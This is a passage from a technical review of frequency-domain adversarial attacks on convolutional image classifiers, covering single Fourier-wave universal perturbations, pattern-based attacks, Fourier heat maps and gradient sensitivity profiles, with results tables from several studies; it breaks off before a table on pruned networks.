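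The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because at 20/255 the perturbation can have an ℓ2 length of 4.35, nearly nine times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Few defenses would withstand a perturbation that large under any norm. The result is also consistent with the theory, whose guarantee holds only up to the maximally robust ε, whatever its value.

An earlier version of the paper instead reports accuracy at a fixed ε of 8/255. A standard network fell from 94.78% to 23.40%, while two networks with ℓ∞ adversarial training kept 82.33% and 83.86%, and two with ℓ2 training kept 84.17% and 86.84%. Faghri and colleagues inferred that ordinary training of deep convolutional networks doesn't have the same implicit bias as in the linear case. If it already produced the most robust network possible, adversarial training with other norms shouldn't improve on it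 so much. The inference is reasonable but doesn't strictly follow, because the linear guarantee concerns training images and smaller perturbations. The results are also hard to reconcile with the final version, because a fall from above 80% at 8/255 to almost nothing at 20/255 would be unusually steep. The earlier attack was perhaps weaker or scaled differently.

Neither version tests the prediction that convolutional networks withstand larger Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks than fully connected ones, because all the models are convolutional. All but one also had special training, which could hide whatever bias ordinary gradient descent produces. A proper test would train both kinds of network on the same images, without adversarial training, and attack both under the Fourier cap and under an ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 attack would help show whether a network that does better under the Fourier cap is just more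 robust in general. The test would also need to match accuracy, since fully connected networks are usually much less accurate on CIFAR-10. The experimenter could stop training the convolutional network early or use only images that both networks classify correctly. The RobustBench results show that the attack works on deep networks, but little about why.

### Why the proof doesn't extend to nonlinear networks

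The duality argument works only if the worst perturbation lowers every example's score by the same amount. In a nonlinear network, the drop depends on the image, so the argument fails.

Under the local linearity that Faghri and colleagues assume in an appendix, training example i keeps its label if

yᵢφ(xᵢ) > ε · ‖∇φ(xᵢ)‖*

where ∇φ(xᵢ) is the input gradient and the star marks the dual norm, which for this attack is the Fourier-ℓ1 norm. The maximally robust ε is the smallest ratio of score to gradient norm over the training set. To get back to a simple margin problem, the appendix needs a further assumption, that the gradient norm is constant near the data.

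Networks can badly violate the first assumption. Suppose the score at an image is 1 and the gradient norm there is 0.1. The formula gives a robust ε of 10. But if the slope in the worst direction rises to 5 at a distance of 0.5, the score is 0.95 there and reaches zero after another 0.19, so the true robust ε is about 0.69. Researchers call this gradient masking. According to the appendix, strong penalties on a network's gradient or curvature can cause it, even though they are meant to make the network more robust.

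Masking also makes attacks that follow the same gradient less reliable, so AutoAttack normally includes a gradient-free method. The Fourier test ran only two gradient-based ones. The risk is modest for the adversarially trained models, which had already been tested on RobustBench against all of AutoAttack under pixel budgets. It is harder to rule out for the corruption-trained models, because RobustBench ranks those by accuracy on corrupted images.

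Local linearity wouldn't be enough in any case, because it can show which networks are robust but not that gradient descent finds them. Faghri and colleagues leave that question open.

### Budgets in later work

Later studies of related questions often use pixel budgets. *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (2023) examines which frequencies a trained classifier needs and which ones attacks exploit. Its attacks work in pixel space, and the one that requires a preset budget mostly uses the standard ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The results therefore describe the frequencies that ordinary attacks exploit but don't measure robustness to attacks that cap every Fourier coefficient.

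*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) shows that adversarially trained networks can also be less robust on new examples when the implicit bias of the optimizer or architecture doesn't match the attack. In its experiments with deep image classifiers, the training algorithm affected robustness more as the perturbations grew. This supports the general idea behind the corollary, that a network's robustness depends on how its implicit bias matches the attack, but it doesn't show whether practical convolutional networks have the particular match that the linear theory describes.

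Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, observe that most frequency-based attacks select frequencies with a mask but still limit the ℓp norm of the perturbation in pixel space. Their attack instead limits a weighted ℓ2 norm of the perturbation's Gabor coefficients. A Gabor wave fades out away from a center, so it has a position as well as a frequency. Because the norm limits the total over all coefficients, an attacker can concentrate the budget on a few of them, which a Fourier-ℓ∞ cap prevents.

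The attack transferred well between models. On ImageNet networks with ordinary training, perturbations computed for one network fooled others 74.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% for AutoAttack. On RobustBench models, the rates were 63.4% and 30.9%. Kouni and colleagues gave both sets of allowed perturbations the same volume to make the budgets comparable. This is a weak guarantee of fairness in thousands of dimensions, because a set can stretch tenfold in half its directions and shrink tenfold in the other half without changing its volume. Some of the attack's advantage may therefore come from longer perturbations in the directions that matter for fooling networks.

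Existing robustness certificates also cover some attacks that cap every Fourier coefficient. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label of a particular image, and several methods provide certificates for the ℓ2 norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a perturbation whose Fourier coefficients are all at most ε has an ℓ2 length of at most 55.4ε, the square root of 3,072 times ε. An ℓ2 certificate with radius 0.5 therefore also covers every Fourier-ℓ∞ attack up to about 2.3/255. Converting a pixel-ℓ∞ certificate gives a much weaker guarantee. A Fourier cap of ε allows a pixel to change by as much as 32ε, so a certificate for 8/255 in pixel space covers only 0.25/255 under the Fourier cap.

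## One wave added to every image

A wave of amplitude 10/255 is faint on a 32-by-32 image, but its two Fourier coefficients are 160/255 each, twenty times the Fourier-ℓ∞ cap of 8/255. Its ℓ2 length is 0.89 per channel, close to the maximum of 1.00 under that cap, so the two attacks can be about equally long even though the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack spreads over all 1,024 frequencies and the single wave uses one conjugate pair. Tsuzuku and Sato proposed the single-wave attack three years before the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack appeared, and their reasoning didn't involve implicit bias.

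### Which inputs convolutional layers amplify most

Every linear map has a set of perpendicular input directions, its right singular vectors, that it sends to perpendicular outputs. It scales each direction by a factor called the singular value. Among perturbations of a given ℓ2 length, the one along the direction with the largest singular value changes the output most. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that for a stack of linear convolutional layers with stride 1 and wrap-around padding, these directions can all be single Fourier waves.

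The proof works frequency by frequency. A layer has one filter for each pair of input and output channels, and each filter multiplies a given wave by one complex number. At each frequency, the layer therefore multiplies the input coefficients (three for a color image) by a small matrix. Stacking layers multiplies these matrices together without mixing frequencies, so each singular vector of the whole stack is one wave with a strength and phase for each of red, green and blue.

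Suppose one filter on a row of 12 pixels has weights −1, 0, 1, and the next has weights ¼, ½, ¼. Together they multiply the amplitudes of frequencies 0 to 6 by 0, 0.93, 1.30, 1, 0.43, 0.07 and 0. The first filter removes the constant and the second removes the fastest wave, so the pair most amplifies a wave in between, at frequency 2.

Skip connections and normalization don't change the result. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which is the same as adding 1 to the central weight of some filters. After training, batch normalization multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which can be included in the filter weights. Strides above 1 do change the result, because the singular vectors can then combine several waves.

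### Symmetry at any weights

The proposition holds for random weights as well as trained ones, because convolution treats every position alike. Implicit bias, by contrast, concerns which weights gradient descent finds. The proposition doesn't imply that a few frequencies affect the layers more than the rest. For example, if there is one channel and each filter has a single nonzero weight, the layers scale every input by the same factor, and changing one pixel changes their output as much as adding a wave.

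It also concerns hidden representations, not the final label. Convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer can represent any linear classifier, including one that depends on only a single pixel. The most damaging ℓ2 perturbation for that classifier changes only that pixel, even if some wave disturbs the hidden layers more. Concluding that waves also change labels efficiently requires a further reason to think that the end-to-end weight vector is concentrated in a few frequencies. For linear networks with full-width filters, implicit bias provides that reason.

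The argument also leaves out nonlinear layers. ReLU keeps some hidden values and sets others to zero, in a pattern that depends on the image, so the network no longer treats every position alike. But a universal perturbation has to work on many images, and Tursynbek, Vilkoviskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Turing Patterns from Cellular Automata*, argue that averaging over those images largely restores the symmetry. If every unit in the first layer is active on the same share c of images, the average squared disturbance after ReLU is c times what it would be without ReLU, so the most disruptive direction on average is again a wave.

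In VGG-19, the share of images on which a unit was active was fairly uniform across units, varying by 8% to 17% of its mean, depending on the layer. For deeper layers, the argument also assumes that activity is independent between layers, and it leaves out pooling. The argument makes universal waves plausible in real networks, but again only as disturbances of hidden layers.

### The attack

The attacker chooses a frequency, builds the real wave from its conjugate pair, and scales the wave to the allowed amplitude. They add it to all three color channels of every image and clip the pixels to the valid range. The attack uses only gray waves with a fixed phase, although the proposition also allows other colors and phases.

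The attacker only has to search for the frequency. A 32-by-32 image has 514 distinct frequencies if conjugate partners count as one, and a 224-by-224 image has 25,090. An ordinary universal perturbation for the larger image has 150,528 separate values. For each candidate frequency, the attacker submits a batch of images with and without the wave and counts how many predicted labels change. This test doesn't require gradients, confidence scores or the training data.

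Small filters respond similarly to neighboring frequencies, so the attacker may not have to try them all. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next frequency to test. *F-Drop&Match* (2021) used the attack at 10/255 to measure how much each frequency changes the output of discriminators, the networks that learn to tell generated images from real ones.

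### Results on small images

Tsuzuku and Sato chose the most effective frequency for each combination of dataset and network. They allowed an amplitude of 10/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), and 30/255 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers). The table gives fool ratios in percent, with the ratios for random noise under the same pixel cap in parentheses.

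| Dataset | LeNet | WideResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 (0.1) | 90.2 (55.8) | 0.1 (0.0) | 0.2 (0.1) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 12.5 (5.4) | 48.1 (11.4) | 83.7 (8.3) | 56.9 (12.6) |
| SVHN | 64.9 (3.1) | 90.8 (5.2) | 0.0 (0.0) | 50.5 (4.6) |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 (5.0) | 82.3 (8.1) | 72.2 (6.8) | 50.7 (5.4) |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4 (13.0) | 93.7 (26.4) | 95.8 (25.9) | 72.3 (22.5) |

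On CIFAR-10, the wave changed 50.7% to 82.3% of labels, while noise changed 5.0% to 8.1%. Perturbation length explains little of this difference, because a wave is only about 22% longer than uniform noise with the same maximum. A perturbation that made a network give every CIFAR-10 image the same label would change about 90% of labels, so at 82.3% the picture can't have had much influence on the prediction.

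Tsuzuku and Sato also tried changing one pixel at a time by up to the full brightness range, and the fool ratio was almost zero in every setting. This is a reasonably fair comparison on CIFAR-10, since a one-pixel change has an ℓ2 length of at most 1 per channel, compared with 0.89 for the wave.

The attack failed on three of the four MNIST networks. Tsuzuku and Sato suspect that the digits are so easy and uniform that networks learn the true signal better. The fourth network changed 55.8% of its labels under random noise alone, so it was fragile in general. VGG's score of zero on SVHN is hard to interpret because a network that had failed to train and gave every image the same label would also score zero on both tests.

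Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that LeNet and DenseNet were often more robust because of max pooling, which mixes frequencies in a way their analysis doesn't cover. This can't be the whole explanation, because VGG also uses max pooling and was among the most fragile networks on both CIFAR datasets.

### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used a single frequency for all four networks. For each network, they compared this attack with the most effective of the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had already computed. The fool ratios are again in percent.

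| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 10/255 | 8.2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| Shared wave, 10/255 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 49.7 | 36.8 |
| Signed wave, 10/255 | 44.1 | 40.1 | 53.3 | 39.5 |
| Optimized universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5 | 49.7 | 64.8 | 56.0 |
| Shared wave, 20/255 | 62.3 | 68.5 | 76.3 | 63.5 |

The optimized perturbations outperformed the plain wave by 11 to 19 percentage points on all four networks, even though the comparison favored the wave. Tsuzuku and Sato chose the wave's frequency by testing on these same networks. They had trained the networks themselves, so the optimized perturbations had been made for other networks and had to transfer.

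The signed wave replaces each positive value with +ε and each negative value with −ε, which turns smooth stripes into hard-edged ones. This makes the main wave about 27% stronger under the same pixel cap and adds weaker waves at other frequencies. The signed wave helped considerably on GoogLeNet but only slightly elsewhere. At 20/255, it did a little worse than the plain wave on ResNet-50 and DenseNet.

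Newer optimization methods are much stronger. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, reached fooling rates of 90.2% to 97.4% at a perturbation size of 10/255 on the networks for which they computed their perturbations. VGG-16 labeled 90.1% of perturbed images "brain coral". When they fed it the perturbation alone, its class scores almost matched the average scores for perturbed images. So the perturbation influenced the output more than the photograph, though it was much fainter.

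One wave is a weak universal perturbation compared with these figures, but an attacker can find it with a simple search and describe it with two whole numbers.

### Which frequencies are fragile

On ImageNet, the most effective waves had middle frequencies, and the networks were relatively robust to high ones. Tsuzuku and Sato then took the Fourier transforms of universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed for six networks. These too were strong at low and middle frequencies, unlike random noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. On the smaller datasets, they found that most of the perturbation from one-step gradient attacks fell on the frequencies where single waves had worked best.

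Neither of these older attacks uses the Fourier transform, so the agreement suggests that the fragile frequencies aren't just a product of the single-wave search. It also contradicts the common belief that adversarial perturbations are always high-frequency. However, Tsuzuku and Sato compared the spectra by eye, and the fragile frequencies varied with the dataset and architecture. A fully connected network in the same experiments mostly had no such frequencies.

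Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, also tested the middle frequencies, but used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform. They applied it to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, as JPEG compression does. They computed universal perturbations within chosen frequency bands and limited the strength of each frequency according to how visible it is to people. Perturbations restricted to the middle bands fooled ResNet-152 on 83.1% of images, compared with 77.0% for ordinary universal perturbations. On five other networks, the difference ranged from −0.6 to +5.8 percentage points.

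The middle bands also did much better than the low or high bands alone, but Deng and Karam count 44 of the 64 frequencies as middle and only 10 each as low and high. Part of the difference may therefore reflect how many frequencies the attacker could use. High-frequency universal perturbations also exist. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (2021), by Zhang, Benz and colleagues, proposes a version without low frequencies because people notice it less.

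### What a pixel budget can test

The linear theory's predictions about single waves assume a limit on the perturbation's Fourier-ℓ1 norm, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato limited the largest pixel change. On a CIFAR-10 channel, their wave has a Fourier-ℓ1 norm of 320/255. The norm is about 16 times as large for uniform noise under the same pixel cap and about 25 times as large for a full-range change to one pixel. Both fooled far fewer images than the wave did, so waves were very effective for their Fourier-ℓ1 norm.

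This is suggestive, but noise and single pixels are weak baselines. Tsuzuku and Sato didn't compare their wave with combinations of several waves with well-chosen phases at the same Fourier-ℓ1 norm. Also, a single wave is the best Fourier-ℓ1 attack on any linear classifier, so its success doesn't show that training has concentrated the weights on a few frequencies.

A direct test would fix the Fourier-ℓ1 norm at, say, 320/255 per channel and let a gradient-based attack distribute it freely across frequencies. If the theory carries over, the attack should end up close to one wave, and convolutional networks should lose more accuracy than fully connected networks that start with similar accuracy.

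### Whether exact waves are special

Many repetitive patterns that aren't exact waves also fool networks. Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2019), in *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise*, used a texture from computer graphics. It consists of copies of one small striped patch scattered at random points. Each copy fades out toward its edges. The stripes all have the same width and direction, so the pattern is concentrated around one frequency.

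They generated 1,000 such patterns with random settings, limited their strength to 12 out of 256 brightness levels, and added each to 5,000 ImageNet images. The table gives the median fool ratio over all patterns.

| Network | Gabor noise | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 55.5% | 21.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Inception v3 | 34.9% | 13.2% |

These results are in one way more striking than those for single waves, because nobody selected the patterns for their effect. The Gabor noise also had no advantage in size, since the random noise changed every pixel by the full 12 levels, the largest perturbation the cap allows. Picking the best of many random noise samples wouldn't have closed the gap either, because the fool ratio barely varied between them. On VGG-19, the middle half of the samples fell between 20.8% and 21.3%.

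The direction of the stripes made little difference, but very wide stripes seemed less effective. The ten patterns that worked best on VGG-19 fooled it on about 70% of images and were also more effective than average on the other two networks. Some images were much more vulnerable than others. On VGG-19, a quarter of the images changed label under at least 90% of the patterns, and another quarter under at most 18.4%.

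Patterns other than stripes also work. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), the same three researchers used Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that graphics programs use for clouds and marble. The noise changed at least 58% of the labels assigned by ImageNet networks without adversarial training. *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* (2021) reports even stronger attacks with other computer-generated textures.

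Zhang, Benz and colleagues tested simpler patterns with a larger limit on the change to each pixel, about 25 brightness levels. Average accuracy over eight ImageNet networks fell to 35.9% with horizontal lines, 32.3% with vertical lines and 25.3% with a checkerboard, compared with 67.3% for uniform noise. A checkerboard with squares wider than one pixel consists mainly of two crossing diagonal waves, whereas evenly spaced lines are closer to a single wave. So two waves can lower accuracy more than one under the same pixel limit. The comparison doesn't isolate the number of waves, though, because the checkerboard's main waves also differ from the lines in direction and possibly in frequency. The checkerboard also roughly halved the average precision of two object detectors, from 37.0% to 18.3% and from 37.9% to 18.0%.

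Tursynbek and colleagues generated Turing patterns (spots and stripes like those on animal coats) by repeatedly applying a filter to a random grid and keeping only the signs. They tuned the filter to each network using only its predicted labels, and changed each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. The best patterns fooled MobileNetV2 on 94.8% of images, VGG-19 on 79.7% and Inception v3 on 54.2%.

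They then took the Fourier transform of some of these patterns and deleted every frequency whose amplitude was clearly below the maximum. The fool ratio barely changed on VGG-19, going from 77.5% to 78.0% for one pattern and from 78.0% to 77.7% for another. Tursynbek and colleagues conclude that these patterns were in effect single Fourier attacks. One type of pattern for Inception v3 was an exception, losing about two points and looking different after the deletion.

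If those patterns were essentially waves, their large advantage over the 49.7% that Tsuzuku and Sato reported for VGG-16 is puzzling. The networks and tuning differed, but color may also have mattered. On MobileNetV2, patterns reached only 60.9% when their three color channels developed independently, but 94.8% when each channel depended on the other two. The singular vectors allow a different strength and phase in each channel, which the single Fourier attack does not use. Its results may therefore understate how fragile networks are to one frequency.

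The attack doesn't require exact waves, but they seem to account for much of the effect of at least some other patterns. The evidence fits a broader weakness in the networks to patterns that repeat at certain scales, of which a single wave is the simplest case.

### Tests on newer models

Universal perturbations still work on convolutional networks. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, report the highest average fooling rates so far for perturbations computed without training images. No one seems to have published a rerun of the single Fourier attack on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest equivalent is in *FastDINOv2* (2025), which measures the error at each frequency in networks trained without labels. Its new training method lowered the error at many frequencies but raised it in the middle-to-high range.

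Other recent experiments use noise that covers a band of frequencies, and their results disagree. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. About half of the answers changed, regardless of whether the noise was low-frequency, high-frequency or unrestricted. In *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026), by contrast, high-frequency perturbations changed the model's internal representations least in three of four runs. Band noise can also hide a frequency to which the model is sensitive, because it divides the perturbation budget among many waves.

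That second paper's software swapped the labels for low-frequency and high-frequency noise because one part of the code put low frequencies at the corners of the grid and another put them at the center. The results were still valid only because the analysis used the measured frequencies instead of the labels.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, added noise to 1,000 ImageNet images at one block frequency at a time. A ResNet-50, a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network became less sensitive, though unevenly, as the frequency rose. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier finding about middle frequencies, because a low frequency within a block may be a middle frequency across the whole image. The slowest non-constant wave in an 8-by-8 block takes 16 pixels per cycle, so it would complete 14 cycles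 across a 224-pixel image.

Liu and colleagues also tried starting their attack from the frequency to which a particular model was most sensitive. This worked slightly better on that model than a start based on the image's own frequencies, but much worse on models with other architectures. Tsuzuku and Sato's shared wave transferred, but only among four convolutional networks they had used to choose it.

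## Measuring sensitivity frequency by frequency

An attacker looking for a single wave tests a classifier at many frequencies and keeps the most effective one. Plotting all the results, with one cell per frequency, gives a Fourier heat map. The map also shows which frequencies the network resists, so researchers can use it to compare networks across all the tested frequencies, not just at their weakest points.

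### Making a heat map

The usual recipe comes from *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues. For each frequency (i,j):

1. Build the real wave U whose only nonzero Fourier coefficients are at (i,j) and its conjugate partner, and scale it to an ℓ2 length of 1.
2. Multiply it by the chosen perturbation length v.
3. Add it to each color channel of each test image with a random sign r, so that the channel x becomes x + r·v·U.
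4. Color the cell at (i,j) according to the share of these images that the network misclassifies.

Conjugate frequencies produce the same wave, so cells opposite each other across the map's center have the same value, and half the map is redundant. Even without the duplicates, a full CIFAR-10 map on 1,000 images takes 514,000 predictions. A full map on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take 1.25 billion. For ImageNet, Yin and colleagues mostly show only the central 63 by 63 cells.

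"A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision" used waves with an L2 norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. If these norms apply to each channel, as the paper's formula implies, the waves have amplitudes of about 45 and 25 brightness levels out of 255, large enough to see easily. In a variant of the paper's heat map, each cell shows how far the wave at that frequency moves the output of a particular layer, averaged over images. This variant needs no labels.

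Tsuzuku and Sato had already made similar maps to choose frequencies for their attack, but with different settings.

| | Yin and colleagues | Tsuzuku and Sato |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity in each cell | Error | Fool ratio |
| Budget | ℓ2 length | Largest pixel change |
| Amplitude on CIFAR-10 | About 45 levels | 10 levels |
| Amplitude on ImageNet | About 25 levels | 20 levels |
| Color of the wave | Random sign in each channel | Gray |
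| Images per cell | 1,000 (CIFAR-10) or 50,000 (ImageNet) | One batch |
| Center of the map | Lowest frequencies | Highest frequencies |

The type of budget hardly affects the pattern, because nearly all waves of the same amplitude also have the same ℓ2 length. The signs of the three color channels matter more. Only two of the eight possible sign combinations give a gray wave, so three quarters of the images in Yin and colleagues' maps receive a colored one. The choice between error and fool ratio matters when the networks differ in ordinary accuracy. A network that misclassifies 13% of unperturbed images has an error of 13% even at frequencies where the wave has no effect, while its fool ratio there is zero.

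Each cell is noisy because it is measured on a single batch, so the highest of several hundred cells is likely to be an overestimate. In Tsuzuku and Sato's maps, the worst frequencies for WideResNet and VGG had fool ratios near 90% on CIFAR-10 and 99% on CIFAR-100. When they evaluated the attack at the chosen frequencies, all four ratios were lower, and VGG's on CIFAR-10 was 72.2%.

### The trade between high and low frequencies

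In 2019, Yin and colleagues compared three ways of training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, the network was highly sensitive to waves at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and adding Gaussian noise to the training images both greatly reduced the error at higher frequencies, but made the network somewhat more fragile at the very lowest ones. A ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian noise on ImageNet showed the same trade-off.

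A further check used random noise confined to a square block of frequencies, always with an ℓ2 norm of 8 per channel. When the block contained only the nine lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two networks. When it contained high frequencies, the other two did far better than the ordinary network.

The same trade-off appeared on images with simulated corruptions. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies, while a larger share of the change from noise and blur is at high frequencies. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over severity levels for the corrupted images.

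| Images | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 82.8 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 77.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

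The evidence is weaker for adversarial training than for Gaussian noise, because the adversarially trained network was already nine points worse on unperturbed images. Compared with their scores on those images, the adversarially trained network lost 10.3 points when contrast was reduced, less than the ordinary network's 14.0. But it lost more with fog, 14.6 points against 6.3.

Later results show more clearly that adversarial training can reduce accuracy under low-frequency corruptions. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images only from 84.6% to 81.8%, but lowered it from 44.6% to 13.7% on foggy images and from 40.9% to 18.5% on low-contrast images. The gain at high frequencies was less dependable. Gaussian-noise training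 lowered the networks' accuracy on defocused images from 59.2% to 38.8%, whereas Yin and colleagues had found a small improvement on ImageNet, from 50.2% to 52.9%. The two studies used different noise strengths, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

The central square in Yin and colleagues' 2019 maps covers a narrower range of frequencies than Tsuzuku and Sato tested, which may explain why the maps also seem to contradict Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that ImageNet networks are relatively robust to high frequencies. The square stops at 31 cycles across the image, while the fastest wave has 112. In a full-size map with waves of length 40, Yin and colleagues found errors of at least 95% in a large area around the center, which is compatible with greater robustness farther out.

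### Reading sensitivity from the gradient

Krishnamachari and colleagues use the input gradient instead of adding waves. Because the Fourier transform is unitary, transforming this gradient gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image's Fourier coefficients, so one gradient computation per image covers every frequency.

One way to measure a network's sensitivity to each frequency is to average the gradient over the color channels, take its Fourier transform, and square each coefficient's amplitude to get its power. With the zero frequency left out, the power is summed in rings around it, and each ring's sum is divided by the total. Averaging these shares over 1,000 images gives the network's profile. The same measure has also been used during training to change which frequencies a network is sensitive to.

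The four-pixel gradient from the Fourier-ℓ∞ example has coefficients 3, −2i, −1 and 2i, so its powers are 9, 4, 1 and 4. Excluding the first, which belongs to the mean, the powers add up to 9. Frequency 1 and its partner make up 8/9 of that total, or 89%, and the fastest wave makes up the other 11%.

Networks with ordinary training were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10 and to low ones on SVHN. On ImageNet, they were generally sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, with a peak in the middle. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets, in line with the 2019 heat maps, but training with Gaussian noise shifted the sensitivity profile only slightly. Krishnamachari and colleagues also made heat maps with waves of length 4. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network made the most errors at medium to high frequencies and the SVHN network at low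 to medium ones, so the two methods roughly agreed.

The gradient's ranking of waves can differ from their ranking at larger lengths, because a gradient describes only very small changes. Suppose a network's score for the correct label exceeds the next one by 1. Along wave A, this lead falls by 0.5 over the first unit of length and then stays level, because the affected ReLU units have switched off. Along wave B, it falls by only 0.1 over the first unit but by 0.5 over each unit after that. A is more dangerous according to the gradient. At length 4, however, the correct label still leads by 0.5 along A but trails by 0.6 along B, so only B changes the network's prediction.

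The profile ignores phase because power doesn't depend on it. Two images may have equally strong gradients at one frequency but with opposite phases, so the same wave raises the loss on one image and lowers it on the other, yet the profile counts both gradients in full. A large share at some frequency therefore means that waves there can do damage if the attacker fits the phase to each image, but a single wave may not fool many images. Averaging the color channels can instead hide a weakness, because a positive gradient for red and an equally negative one for green cancel.

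The profile is also relative. Making every gradient ten times larger leaves the shares unchanged, so two networks with identical profiles may differ greatly in robustness. Ring size affects the shares too, because outer rings contain more frequencies. On a 32-by-32 image, the innermost ring has 8 coefficients and the fifteenth has 84. A gradient with equal power at every frequency would have 0.8% of its power in the innermost ring and 8.2% in the fifteenth, which looks like a preference for high frequencies. Some of the high-frequency peak on CIFAR-10 may come from this difference in ring size.

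Measuring the gradient's power by ring is a poor test of the linear theory, which predicts that a network relies on *few* frequencies but not which ones. A ring can have the same share of the power whether the gradient is confined to one wave or spread over the entire ring. Averaging over images hides more detail, since each image's gradient might use only a few frequencies while the average covers many. A better test would count how many coefficients hold most of the gradient's power for each image separately.

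### How to read a heat map

If the perturbation length is too small, every cell of the map stays close to the error on unperturbed images, and if it is too large, every cell approaches the error of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, Krishnamachari and colleagues' ordinary network had 94.9% accuracy on unperturbed images, but its average accuracy over the whole map was 40.8% at length 3 and 31.5% at length 4. On SVHN, the corresponding figures were 96.4%, 81.9% and 77.4%. A length that separates frequencies well on one dataset may therefore be too large or too small on another. Maps at several lengths would help, as would plotting the smallest length that causes a chosen error at each frequency.

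Pixel values can't go below black or above white, so clipping removes part of a wave in dark or bright areas. On a black background, which covers most of an MNIST image, only the positive half of the wave remains. A wave with an amplitude of 30 levels becomes a wave of 15 levels at the original frequency, a general brightening of 9.5 levels, a wave of 6.4 levels at twice the frequency, and weaker waves at other frequencies. The cell for one frequency then shows the effect of a weaker perturbation that contains several frequencies. This may have contributed to the weak results of the single Fourier attack on MNIST.

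Heat maps show a network's error under perturbations of the same length at every frequency, but photographs have much less power at high frequencies. Their amplitude is roughly inversely proportional to frequency, so a wave with 16 cycles is naturally about one sixteenth as strong as a wave with one cycle. A perturbation of the same length is therefore about 16 times larger at 16 cycles than at one, relative to what the image already contains at each frequency. A network has to amplify weak frequencies to use them, which also amplifies an attacker's wave, so high error at high frequencies doesn't show that the network relies mainly on them. Equal lengths suit a comparison of attacks with equal budgets, but a study of natural distortions would need to scale each wave to the images' amplitude at its frequency.

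Each cell of the heat map shows an average error over many images, with the wave not fitted to any of them. An attacker can choose the best phase and color for each image or combine several frequencies, so a low error in one cell doesn't guarantee that the network would withstand an attack using that frequency. Yin and colleagues also ran a standard gradient attack, which looks for a separate perturbation for each image. The successful perturbations were about equally strong at all frequencies against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, but stronger at low frequencies against the adversarially trained one. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that the spectra of such perturbations closely resemble the gradient profile of the network under attack. This only weakly confirms the profile, because the attack follows the same gradient.

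A network with a better heat map can still do worse on natural distortions such as fog. Yin and colleagues generated random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency and trained a network on it. The network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% for the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% for the heaviest. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. The noise also had random phases, whereas real fog forms coherent patches, and a heat map can't show that difference.

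Researchers often summarize a sensitivity map by grouping its frequencies into low and high bands, but they draw the boundary differently. Yin and colleagues use squares, Krishnamachari and colleagues use circles, and others use diamonds. A wave with eight cycles in each direction is at distance 8 from the center by the square measure, 11.3 by the circular measure, and 16 by the diamond measure.

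### Sparse networks

Pruning makes a network smaller by setting most of its weights to zero. Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, used heat maps to find out what this does to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the prunable weights. For each frequency they calculated

(error of pruned network − error of dense network) / error of dense network

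and averaged the results over a low band, defined by |i| + |j| ≤ 8, and a high band containing everything else. The table gives these increases in percent, together with accuracy on unperturbed images, which was 96.12% for the dense network.

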